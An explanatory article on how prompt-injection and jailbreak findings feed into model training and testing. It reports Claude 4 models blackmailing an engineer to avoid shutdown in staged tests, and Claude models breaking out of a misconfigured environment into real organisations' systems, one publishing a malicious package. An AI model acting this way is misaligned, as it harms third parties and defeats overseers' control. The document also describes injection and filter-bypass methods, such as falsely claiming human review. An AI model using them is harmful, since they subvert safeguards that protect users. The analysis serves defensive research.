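- $\theta$ (theta) stands for the model's weights, which are the only thing that training changes.
- $c$ is a situation: a system prompt, a set of tools, some private records and a genuine request. $P$ is the range of situations the developer draws from, with some more common than others.
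- $a$ is the text of an attack, and $S$ is the set of attacks the developer considers.
- $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly in situation $c$ with attack $a$ added.
- $\max_{a\in S}$ picks the attack in $S$ that does the most harm in that situation.
- $t$ is an ordinary task, including the harmless look-alikes, and $Q$ is the range of such tasks. $L_{\text{task}}$ is high when the model does one badly.
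- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, over situations in the first term and over tasks in the second.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is a number the developer chooses. It sets how much ordinary work counts compared with resisting attacks.

The simplest loss is 1 if the model requests the other customer's order and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is the rate at which attacks succeed, which makes it good for testing. It's less convenient for supervised training, because a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change the number of mistakes. Supervised training therefore uses the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target answer. This loss falls with any increase in that probability, from 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 to 0.11 at 0.9.

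Suppose $S$ contains three attacks, and on a typical ticket the hidden text succeeds 60% of the time, the fake warehouse note 20% and the German invoice 5%. The objective uses the 60% rather than the 28% average, because a real attacker would use the attack that works best. Once training has cut the hidden text's success rate to 10%, the warehouse note becomes the worst attack. The developer then has to train against that and search again for the next one.

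Developers can't check every possible text, so they use an automated search to approximate the maximum. If the search never finds a certain kind of attack, that kind isn't in $S$ and the training doesn't directly address it.

The objective also assumes a stronger attacker than the one in Google's tests, because it lets the attacker choose a different text for each situation. Google's attacker had to choose a single text without knowing the conversation or the private data. Suppose one text works only on the first of two tickets and another works only on the second. An attacker who can tailor the text succeeds both times, while one who has to pick a single text succeeds half the time. Someone attacking a support assistant falls between these two, since they write the whole ticket but can't see the shop's system prompt or records.

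The second term is needed because a model can easily resist attacks by being useless. Shi and colleagues mention earlier research that used a similar loss, with one part for resisting attacks and another for keeping the model useful. The value of $\lambda$ can change which model is preferred. Suppose the worst attack succeeds against one candidate model on 5% of tickets, and that model mishandles 10% of ordinary ones, while for another model the figures are 15% and 3%. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 0.15 and 0.18, so the first model has the lower total. With $\lambda = 3$ they are 0.35 and 0.24, so the second does. A shop whose assistant can send customer records might prefer the first model, and a company whose assistant only drafts text might prefer the second, but if they rent the same model they get the same tradeoff.

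### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

OpenAI's training of the Atlas browser agent is close to this objective in spirit. The automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, does the maximising. The loop works roughly like this:

1. While reasoning about a target, the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
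3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before it commits to a final version.
4. The attacker's successes and failures become the signal that trains it to attack better.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the best attacker it has, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.
6. OpenAI releases the new version, as it did to all Atlas users in December 2025, and keeps searching.

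The simulator matters because its record shows the attacker where the agent treated the attack as suspicious or lost track. OpenAI wanted attacks that lead an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps to a harmful result, such as a bank transfer, and a bare "failed" at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Google dealt with the problem of uninformative failures by counting edits, but its attacks needed only one extra tool call.

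OpenAI's attacker can also read the agent's private reasoning, so it should find attacks sooner than outsiders, who can't see that reasoning. That advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an agent's written reasoning leaves out why it trusted an email, the attacker has less to learn from.

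OpenAI writes that it can take techniques it sees real attackers using, imitate them in the loop too, and change its defences accordingly, but it gives no example of this. It also learns from the attacks where to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it puts in front of the model.

OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, which it compares to scams that people keep adapting. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* also covers a similar warning that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same month.

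### What an outside report can add

A developer with a good automated attacker may already have a thousand versions of the hidden paragraph, so another copy wouldn't change the model. An outside report is useful for training only if it contains something the developer's own search would have missed. OpenAI's post suggests such reports are getting harder to produce. It says the automated attacker found strategies that did not appear in a human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

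OpenAI doesn't say how many of the outsiders' strategies the automated attacker failed to find, so we can't judge from that comparison what outsiders still contribute.

Anthropic has published a comparison that runs both ways, though for jailbreaks of its filters and not for training. Its automated system, Anvil, attacked the filters that guard against biological weapons, as human participants in its bug bounties had done. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported the results in November, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anthropic sampled attacks from both sides and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies:

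| Who found the strategy | Number |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| People only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

People found 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil found 36, but Anvil carried them out better. Its average score was higher on 21 of the 30 strategies that both found, and the six that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people found. Anthropic had aimed to match or beat all its bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

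A developer could read these figures as a reason to stop paying outsiders. For training, though, a weak attack of a new kind may be worth more than a strong attack of a familiar kind, because an automated system can take the new idea and improve it. A third of the strategies in this comparison came only from people. (The exact share depends on how finely Claude divided the attacks and on which ones Anthropic sampled, so it's a rough guide.)

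The developer has almost certainly seen hidden text like the support assistant's before, but may not have seen the setting. Many practice tasks for prompt injection have a trusted user and a malicious third party, as in Google's tests, where the user asks for a summary of an email that somebody else wrote. In the retailer's case, the customer is both, so the model has to help the person who wrote the ticket with their own order while refusing them access to anyone else's. If the developer's simulator has no task like that, its attacker can run for months without finding this weakness. The tester should therefore describe the arrangement of tools, data and users at the top of the report and put the hidden text further down.

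### How far the training carried in Gemini

Google measured how well this sort of training works once attackers adapt to it. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best injection from each search method made the model reveal a passport number. The searches ran directly against each model, without outside safeguards.

| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
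| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points, which Shi and colleagues describe as an average reduction of about 47%.

The training also helped with the calendar tool, which was not in the training set, so what the model had learned was not limited to email. But TAP still found a single text that worked on the calendar 94.6% of the time, and it needed only 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0. The cost wouldn't stop many attackers, since a highly successful injection against the Flash version of Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10 to find.

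Before searching for new attacks, Shi and colleagues ran an easier test, replaying old attacks they had tuned against Gemini 2.0. The set contained 1,799 prompts and five tools that were not in the training set. These attacks had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. If the team had stopped there, it would have thought the new model much safer than it was.

The same would happen with the support assistant. If the developer trains on the tester's paragraph and then tries that paragraph again, the attack will probably fail, and the developer can close the ticket. A better test would repeat the search from scratch against the new model and use the best attack it finds.

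Even the harder test has limits, most of which Shi and colleagues point out. They used the same three search methods to make the training data and to test the model, so nobody knows how it would do against a fourth. The attacks needed only one extra tool call. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training. Over successive versions, the team found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. They suspect that this held back the improvement against natural-language attacks, in which case the training helped more than the table shows.

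On the calendar task, a few sentences of warning in the prompt protected against the attack far better than retraining did, which complicates the case for sending every finding to training. The team had used the same warning to produce its target answers. With the warning in place, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had no special training. Against the retrained Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it, so retraining added a little protection beyond the warning.

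The warning tells the model not to share any private information, but users sometimes want it shared, so this isn't a general solution. Shi and colleagues also think it may work less well against more complicated attacks, though a retailer could try a similar sentence in an afternoon.

### Why training on single cases disappoints

Anthropic tested more directly what happens when a developer trains on examples that closely resemble a failure, though the failure was unrelated to security. In staged tests, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer, to pursue a goal or avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this out, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.

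The researchers first generated scenarios much like those in the tests, each giving the model an incentive to misbehave. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well and trained on them. Despite this similarity to the tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then changed the answers by adding instructions, when generating the transcripts, that led the model to discuss its values and reasons. They removed those instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

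Training on cases like the test nearly solved the problem by the original measure, but it brought no such improvement on separate automated audits, which looked for bad behaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes the failure harder to detect without making the model much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples.

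A different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools and no incentive to misbehave. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the original test as about 85 million tokens of the imitation scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the separate audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers, which Claude rewrote to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training.

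Other work at Anthropic supports this. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications, which are statements of how a model should act, and then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models adopted different values. So one model might learn "respect who owns the data" and another "be suspicious of white text" from the same thousand practice tickets, depending on what each had learned beforehand.

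Training on a single case works poorly because the model could learn many different lessons from it. The developer wants the model to learn the general rule, but it gets the same reward if it only learns to ignore a certain phrase or formatting trick. More copies of the case don't help, since the shortcut works on them too. Varied cases rule out some of the shortcuts, and a target answer that includes the reason for the response may rule out more.

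Applying the Anthropic results to security findings requires some caution. Blackmail in a staged scenario is a failure of judgement, with no attacker trying to trick the model using text refined over 2,000 attempts. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the failure is sensible for narrow problems, such as weakness to a specific jailbreak. Prompt injection seems to combine a narrow problem, resisting a particular hidden paragraph, with the broad one of deciding whose instructions count.

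A developer could try similar advice data for the support assistant, using conversations in which a shop owner asks which requests in a pile of tickets the staff should act on, and the model says which and why. These conversations would be cheap to produce and would contain no attacks that could leak. It is unclear whether training on them would make a model harder to hijack, so the developer would need to run the separate calendar-style test to find out.

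*Teaching Claude Why* gives a strong reason to collect findings from applications. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety training consisted of chats without tools. The team now thinks this gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour, because the model hadn't learned how to behave when it could use tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the existing training tasks substantially reduced the problem, even though the tools didn't help with the tasks. A report from a working application can show a developer that its training lacks a whole type of setting, which is much more useful than another attack text.

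### Timing and side effects

A developer gathers its post-training material before a release, so a finding that arrives afterward has to wait for the next version. The wait is shorter for a product with its own version of the model, such as the Atlas agent, because the developer has only one product to retest. It is longer for the support assistant, which runs on a general model that thousands of companies rent, because each new version has to work for all of them.

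The hidden paragraph may not work on the next version of the model anyway, just as most of Google's old attacks failed on Gemini 2.5. The pretend shop and its scoring rule stay useful much longer, because a developer who keeps them can search for new attacks on every candidate model.

Training can also impair other behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which adversarial training caused a small but noticeable loss of general ability, and present Gemini 2.5 as a counterexample. Coding agents could be affected, for instance, because they are supposed to follow the instructions in a project's own files. If the support-assistant examples taught the model to disregard instructions in documents, the retailer's customers would be safer, but a software company's agent would start ignoring its style guide. A developer who anticipates this problem can guard against it by including coding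 tasks among the ordinary tasks in $Q$.

Later training can also weaken the new resistance. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from training on documents about the constitution, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, persisted through subsequent reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but the result concerns character rather than resistance to injections.

### Doing without customers' data

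The data terms described earlier normally prevent the developer from training on the retailer's real tickets, but the developer shouldn't need them, because the weakness doesn't depend on the record belonging to a real person. Google's team invented its conversations, which were up to ten turns long, and the passport numbers and passwords in them.

Invented tickets are less realistic, because a language model asked for a customer complaint tends to write a tidy one. Real tickets contain quoted replies four layers deep, legal footers, half a sentence in another language and a photo of the wrong parcel. The developer is therefore training on its own guess at $P$ in the objective. If every attack in the practice set appears in a short, neat ticket, the model may do worse on one at the bottom of a long, messy thread.

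The retailer can help without handing over anything private. Its staff know what the tickets look like, and in an afternoon they could write a dozen fake ones in the same style for the tester to attach to the report.

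## Checking whether evidence from use changed a later model

Some months after the tester sends the report, the developer releases a new version of the model. The developer may never say whether the report influenced it, so the tester has to work that out without the developer's help. The easiest check is to compare dates. A report that arrived a week before the new version came out was almost certainly too late to affect its training. If the report arrived early enough, the tester can attack both the old and new versions and compare the results.

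### Retesting the support assistant

The tester can't use the retailer's live assistant for this because its lookup is now narrower. The tester needs a mock shop with the original wide lookup, and should keep the tool descriptions, system prompt and temperature from the first test. Both model versions should be run in the same week, because the developer may have changed the filters on its servers since the first test. Developers eventually retire old versions, so a tester who waits too long can't compare them.

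Using the same tools matters a great deal. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, with extended thinking on, the attack got through 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. A tester who changed the tools between versions could easily mistake a difference like that for the effect of training. (If those attempts were independent, 200 of them would be practically certain to succeed. Some scenarios must be much harder to break than others, so the tester should spread the runs over many.)

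Filters can mislead the tester in the same way. Turning safeguards on lowered the 78.6% to 57.1% with the same model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks a particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anyone who retried that jailbreak through the product would have seen what looked like an almost perfect repair, but the classifier alone could explain it.

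Some developers offer a way around this. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If an attack in either area works on Mythos but fails on Fable, the safeguards are probably stopping it. But organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, and a pentester with a single finding from a late-parcel ticket may not qualify. Without access, the tester can still count explicit blocks separately from cases in which the model read the ticket and ignored the hidden paragraph.

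The tester also needs variants of the attack that the developer has never seen, such as a fake note from the warehouse, a German invoice, or a request for a customer's address instead of an order. The tester should write these before trying any on the new version, and include every one in the results. Keeping only the ones that work would make it look as if nothing had improved.

### Reading the results

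Suppose the tester gets these (invented) results, with the 200 runs of new variants spread over 20 different texts:

| | Old version | New version | Fall in success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 120 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 45 points (37 to 53) |
| New variants | 120 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 5 points (−5 to 15) |

The original attack now works a quarter as often, a drop too large to be chance. The variants' success rate may not have changed at all, and its true interval is wider than the table shows because runs of the same text tend to end the same way. So the new version resists the original attack text better, but resists that type of attack little or no better. We would expect this result if the developer had added the report's text, or close copies of it, to the training data and done little else.

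Other explanations would produce the same numbers:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A filter on the developer's servers recognises the text | Look for explicit blocks, or use a route with fewer filters |
| The attack depended on quirks of the old version | Rerun other old attacks that nobody reported |
| Somebody published the text, and it entered the new version's pre-training data | Search for it online, and try a similar text that was never published |
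| The new version reads less of a long ticket, or uses tools less | Check that it still answers ordinary tickets |
| The test set-up changed | Rerun the old version on the same day |

The explanation about quirks is easy to overlook. A tester usually adjusts an attack until it works on one version, and such attacks often fail on the next version for no particular reason. For example, most of Google's old injections failed on Gemini 2.5, but new searches still found ones that worked. If the tester also refined the variants on the old version, they should have been just as fragile, so the fact that they still work counts against this explanation. If the tester wrote the variants without trying them, the explanation remains quite plausible.

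If the variants had also fallen to 30 successes in 200, the retailer would have had much better news, but the tester would have learned less about the report. A drop that broad could come from the report, from the developer's own red team, or from a general improvement in the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a real example. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, injections succeeded 5.5% of the time after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The newer model is evidently harder to fool with attacks of that kind, but the two percentages contain no information about whose findings helped. (Nor do they cover every attack. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code succeeded against Opus 5 without planting any instructions.)

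This makes it hard to assign credit. Outsiders can find signs of training that only taught the model one text, but if training removed the whole weakness, the improvement looks the same as progress from any other source.

A testing company with many findings could learn more by running an experiment, which a tester with a single finding can't do. It would take, say, 20 unrelated weaknesses in the same model, report ten of them chosen by coin toss, and wait for the next version. General progress should affect both groups about equally, so if the reported weaknesses shrank much more than the others, the reports probably made the difference. The company would have to withhold ten weaknesses for months. It could exclude any dangerous ones from the experiment and report the withheld ones after the next release, but some security professionals would still refuse.

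The developer can answer this question directly because it has the dates and the training data, and it can train one copy of the model with the new examples and one without. For outsiders, the best remaining evidence is what developers have published about particular cases. The table compares three of these cases.

| Case | Who supplied the evidence | First repair | Training data or reward | Tests |
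|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | ChatGPT users and OpenAI's staff | New system prompt in two days, old version back in about four | OpenAI promised changes | Tests for flattery before each launch |
| Government testers, 2025 | US and UK institutes | One business day for the fastest | Training for filters | Filters measured against the testers' jailbreaks |
| Claude incidents, 2026 | Anthropic's records of its own tests | Anthropic stopped the tests on the day it began its review | Anthropic is expanding training it had already begun | New tests before each release |

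### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The fault involved no attack, so it wasn't a security finding, but it is useful here because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both the training that caused it and the response.

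OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In reinforcement learning, the developer scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight on each signal shapes what the model learns. OpenAI's April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

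A modest change in how much thumbs ratings count can change which answer training favours. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

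So evidence from use had already changed the model's weights, and it made the model worse. Training teams risk the same result if they learn from feedback buttons, as Google's security executives proposed for content problems. A thumbs-down can mean that the model did something wrong, or that it told the user something unwelcome.

Before launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' preferences, so it shared a weakness with the new reward and was unlikely to reveal that weakness. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

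Restoring the old version changed which weights users received but involved no new training. A retest would have found less flattery on both old and new prompts, which normally suggests that training worked broadly. To interpret the result correctly, the tester would have had to notice that the model was an earlier version.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement. Such tests can affect training indirectly, because a candidate model that fails has to go back to the training team. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also promised to refine the company's training techniques and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither post reports how much the model flattered users before and after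 such a change, so the promised tests are better documented than any retraining.

### The government testers' findings in 2025

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are government bodies that test AI systems. In 2025 they had nearly everything the support-assistant tester lacks, including unreleased prototypes, internal documents and regular meetings with the engineers.

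OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

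That is much too fast for retraining, so the fix was almost certainly in the software. It was the right fix because it broke the chain of steps whether or not the model could still be hijacked. OpenAI's post doesn't mention any training to make the agent harder to hijack.

From May 2025, AISI tried to get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met roughly once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI writes that some led to product changes, some to fixes in how it enforced its policies, and some to "focused training" for its classifiers, but it doesn't say how many led to each.

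So the findings were used to train the filters, not the model they protect. That kind of training can be very effective. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and by the end a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during its development. But a company that rents a model without those filters doesn't get this protection.

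Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes changes to Claude's safeguards but doesn't mention any change to Claude's own training. Testers found several weaknesses in Claude's filters, the Constitutional Classifiers. They could get material past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed it, which Anthropic patched. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards in response rather than block only that attack.

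Much of this work was explicitly an attack on the filters, so the filters improved. Filters are also quicker to change than models, which suited weekly or even daily contact. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the training teams ignored the testers. The cases show how much outsiders can achieve with good access, but they are poor evidence about whether findings reach a model's weights.

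The testers' own statements add little detail. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the companies' posts. A short NIST notice about CAISI mentions concrete security improvements and also refers readers to the companies' posts. The public therefore knows what these findings changed mainly from the companies that made the changes.

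### The Claude incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for machine-learning models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its own records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth.

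In each test, Anthropic told Claude to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, and said that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, was misconfigured. Claude models then entered real organisations' systems. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

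The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the incidents. Anthropic found the evidence in its own logs, which it checked because of a competitor's disclosure. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April and the fourth from January, so months had passed before Anthropic checked, though it acted within a day of doing so.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause, which affects what needs repair. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, which mainly calls for better test environments, than to a failure of the model. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

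Much of the evidence came from replaying the records with one detail changed. When Anthropic replayed the record of Claude Opus 4.7 unaltered, the model acted against the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A training team can use this result to decide what to train. Opus 4.7 already recognised the target as real, so more practice at recognising real systems would have done little, and it needed training to check whether it had permission.

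Anthropic then placed newer models at the same decision points. The table shows how often each model held back at the next step.

| Record replayed | Model from the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 23% | 100% | About 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | About 48% | About 82% |

Someone who replayed only the Mythos 5 record would have thought that Opus 5 had solved the problem, and someone who replayed only the research model's record would have thought the opposite. For the same reason, the support-assistant tester needs more than one ticket.

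In a replay, a model also has to continue from another model's actions, so Anthropic built new simulated versions of the situation and ran them from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic warns against taking these rates literally, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

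The fall from 82% to about a third may not show that a finding changed a later model, because the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22% on the same test. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on it, and the two models that followed were no better than the ones before it. Progress is clearer on a separate test of whether models try to escape a sandbox, where scores fell from 48% for Opus 4.7 and 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

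The incidents cannot have caused the improvement in one of the two newer models, Claude Opus 5. Its training was already over by 24 July, when Anthropic identified the first three incidents and published the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, and it attributes the improvement to "independent training changes".

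Some of those changes had begun in the spring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults such as being broken or rewarding a model for cheating. It put the flagged tasks back only after repairing them. An outsider comparing the models from before and after July could easily have attributed the effects of this work to the incidents.

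Anthropic also found a training decision that probably contributed. It had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on tasks designed to teach the model its limits. In one such task, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting that. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them more usable. That version had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

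Anthropic later went back to a copy of the model from midway through training, which outsiders can't do, and continued training it with a wider set of these tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 had reached 4.1. Because both models came from the same starting point, this is much better evidence that a kind of training changes a behaviour than any comparison between releases. It doesn't show that the incidents caused the training, since early versions of the tasks already existed.

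In July Anthropic wrote that it would "focus more training" on the behaviour behind the malicious package. In September it said that it was expanding the practice tasks, partly by making some existing tasks impossible and rewarding the model for stopping. It also said that it would no longer accept the same compromise between alignment and convenience. These commitments are specific enough for outsiders to ask about later. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and employees for its own investigation.

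The changes to tests are easier to confirm. Anthropic added the simulated situations to its standard pre-release checks. In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card for the next models, which has sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and the publication of harmful packages. So the finding had a lasting effect on what Anthropic measures, and a future model that behaves like Mythos 5 should be less likely to pass the checks.

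Outside testers can't always repeat such checks before a release. AISI's tests had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic then declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI therefore couldn't check in advance whether Mythos 5.1 still took such actions. Mowshowitz's contents list for the 5.2 card includes a section on AISI testing, so the interruption seems to have been temporary.

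### Deployers' findings and system cards

The evidence in these three cases came from ChatGPT's users, from government teams that the developers had invited in, and from Anthropic's own logs, not from a deployer's application. Irregular, an outside company that built an environment for Claude to work in, comes closest to a deployer, but Anthropic found the first incidents by searching its own records, not through a report from Irregular.

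Three cases that developers chose to write about are not enough to show that no deployer's finding has ever changed a model. A developer could train on such a report and never mention it because of confidentiality or legal liability. The cases do show that, to credit a finding convincingly in public, a developer would need to name it, give its date, identify the change in training, and compare versions of the model with and without that change. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 includes most of this, but the improvement came largely from work already under way.

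Such credits might appear in system cards, where developers describe how they tested a model. These cards do draw on outside evidence. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers external red teaming, a live bug bounty for prompt injection, and reports from pilot use. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent describes a set of difficult test conversations that OpenAI designed to represent real use. In these ways, experience from applications can affect which models a developer is willing to release.

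It's much harder to learn what happened to an individual report. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and that 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI's engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch, according to the article, but those fixes could have been filters, product settings, more training or any mixture of these. In their descriptions of the government testers' work, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many reports led to retraining.

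The cards' descriptions of training may not help either. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the 5.2 card and those in earlier cards, although the models came out more than three months after Anthropic discovered the incidents. Readers couldn't tell from that summary whether the promised training had taken place.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says it used what it learned from real cases of misuse to strengthen its "safeguards". That word can cover classifiers, account bans and the model's own training, so readers need an explicit statement about the model's weights to know whether a finding changed them.

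Sometimes a card does distinguish changes to the system prompt from changes in training. In the June card, Anthropic reports weaknesses that included some areas of child safety. It says it had largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, and was working to address them in training for future releases. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved that model's handling of harmful requests, so the model's safety on claude.ai still depended partly on the prompt. Companies that rent the model don't get those instructions automatically, and someone who retests a finding only on claude.ai may credit the new model with an improvement that came from the prompt.
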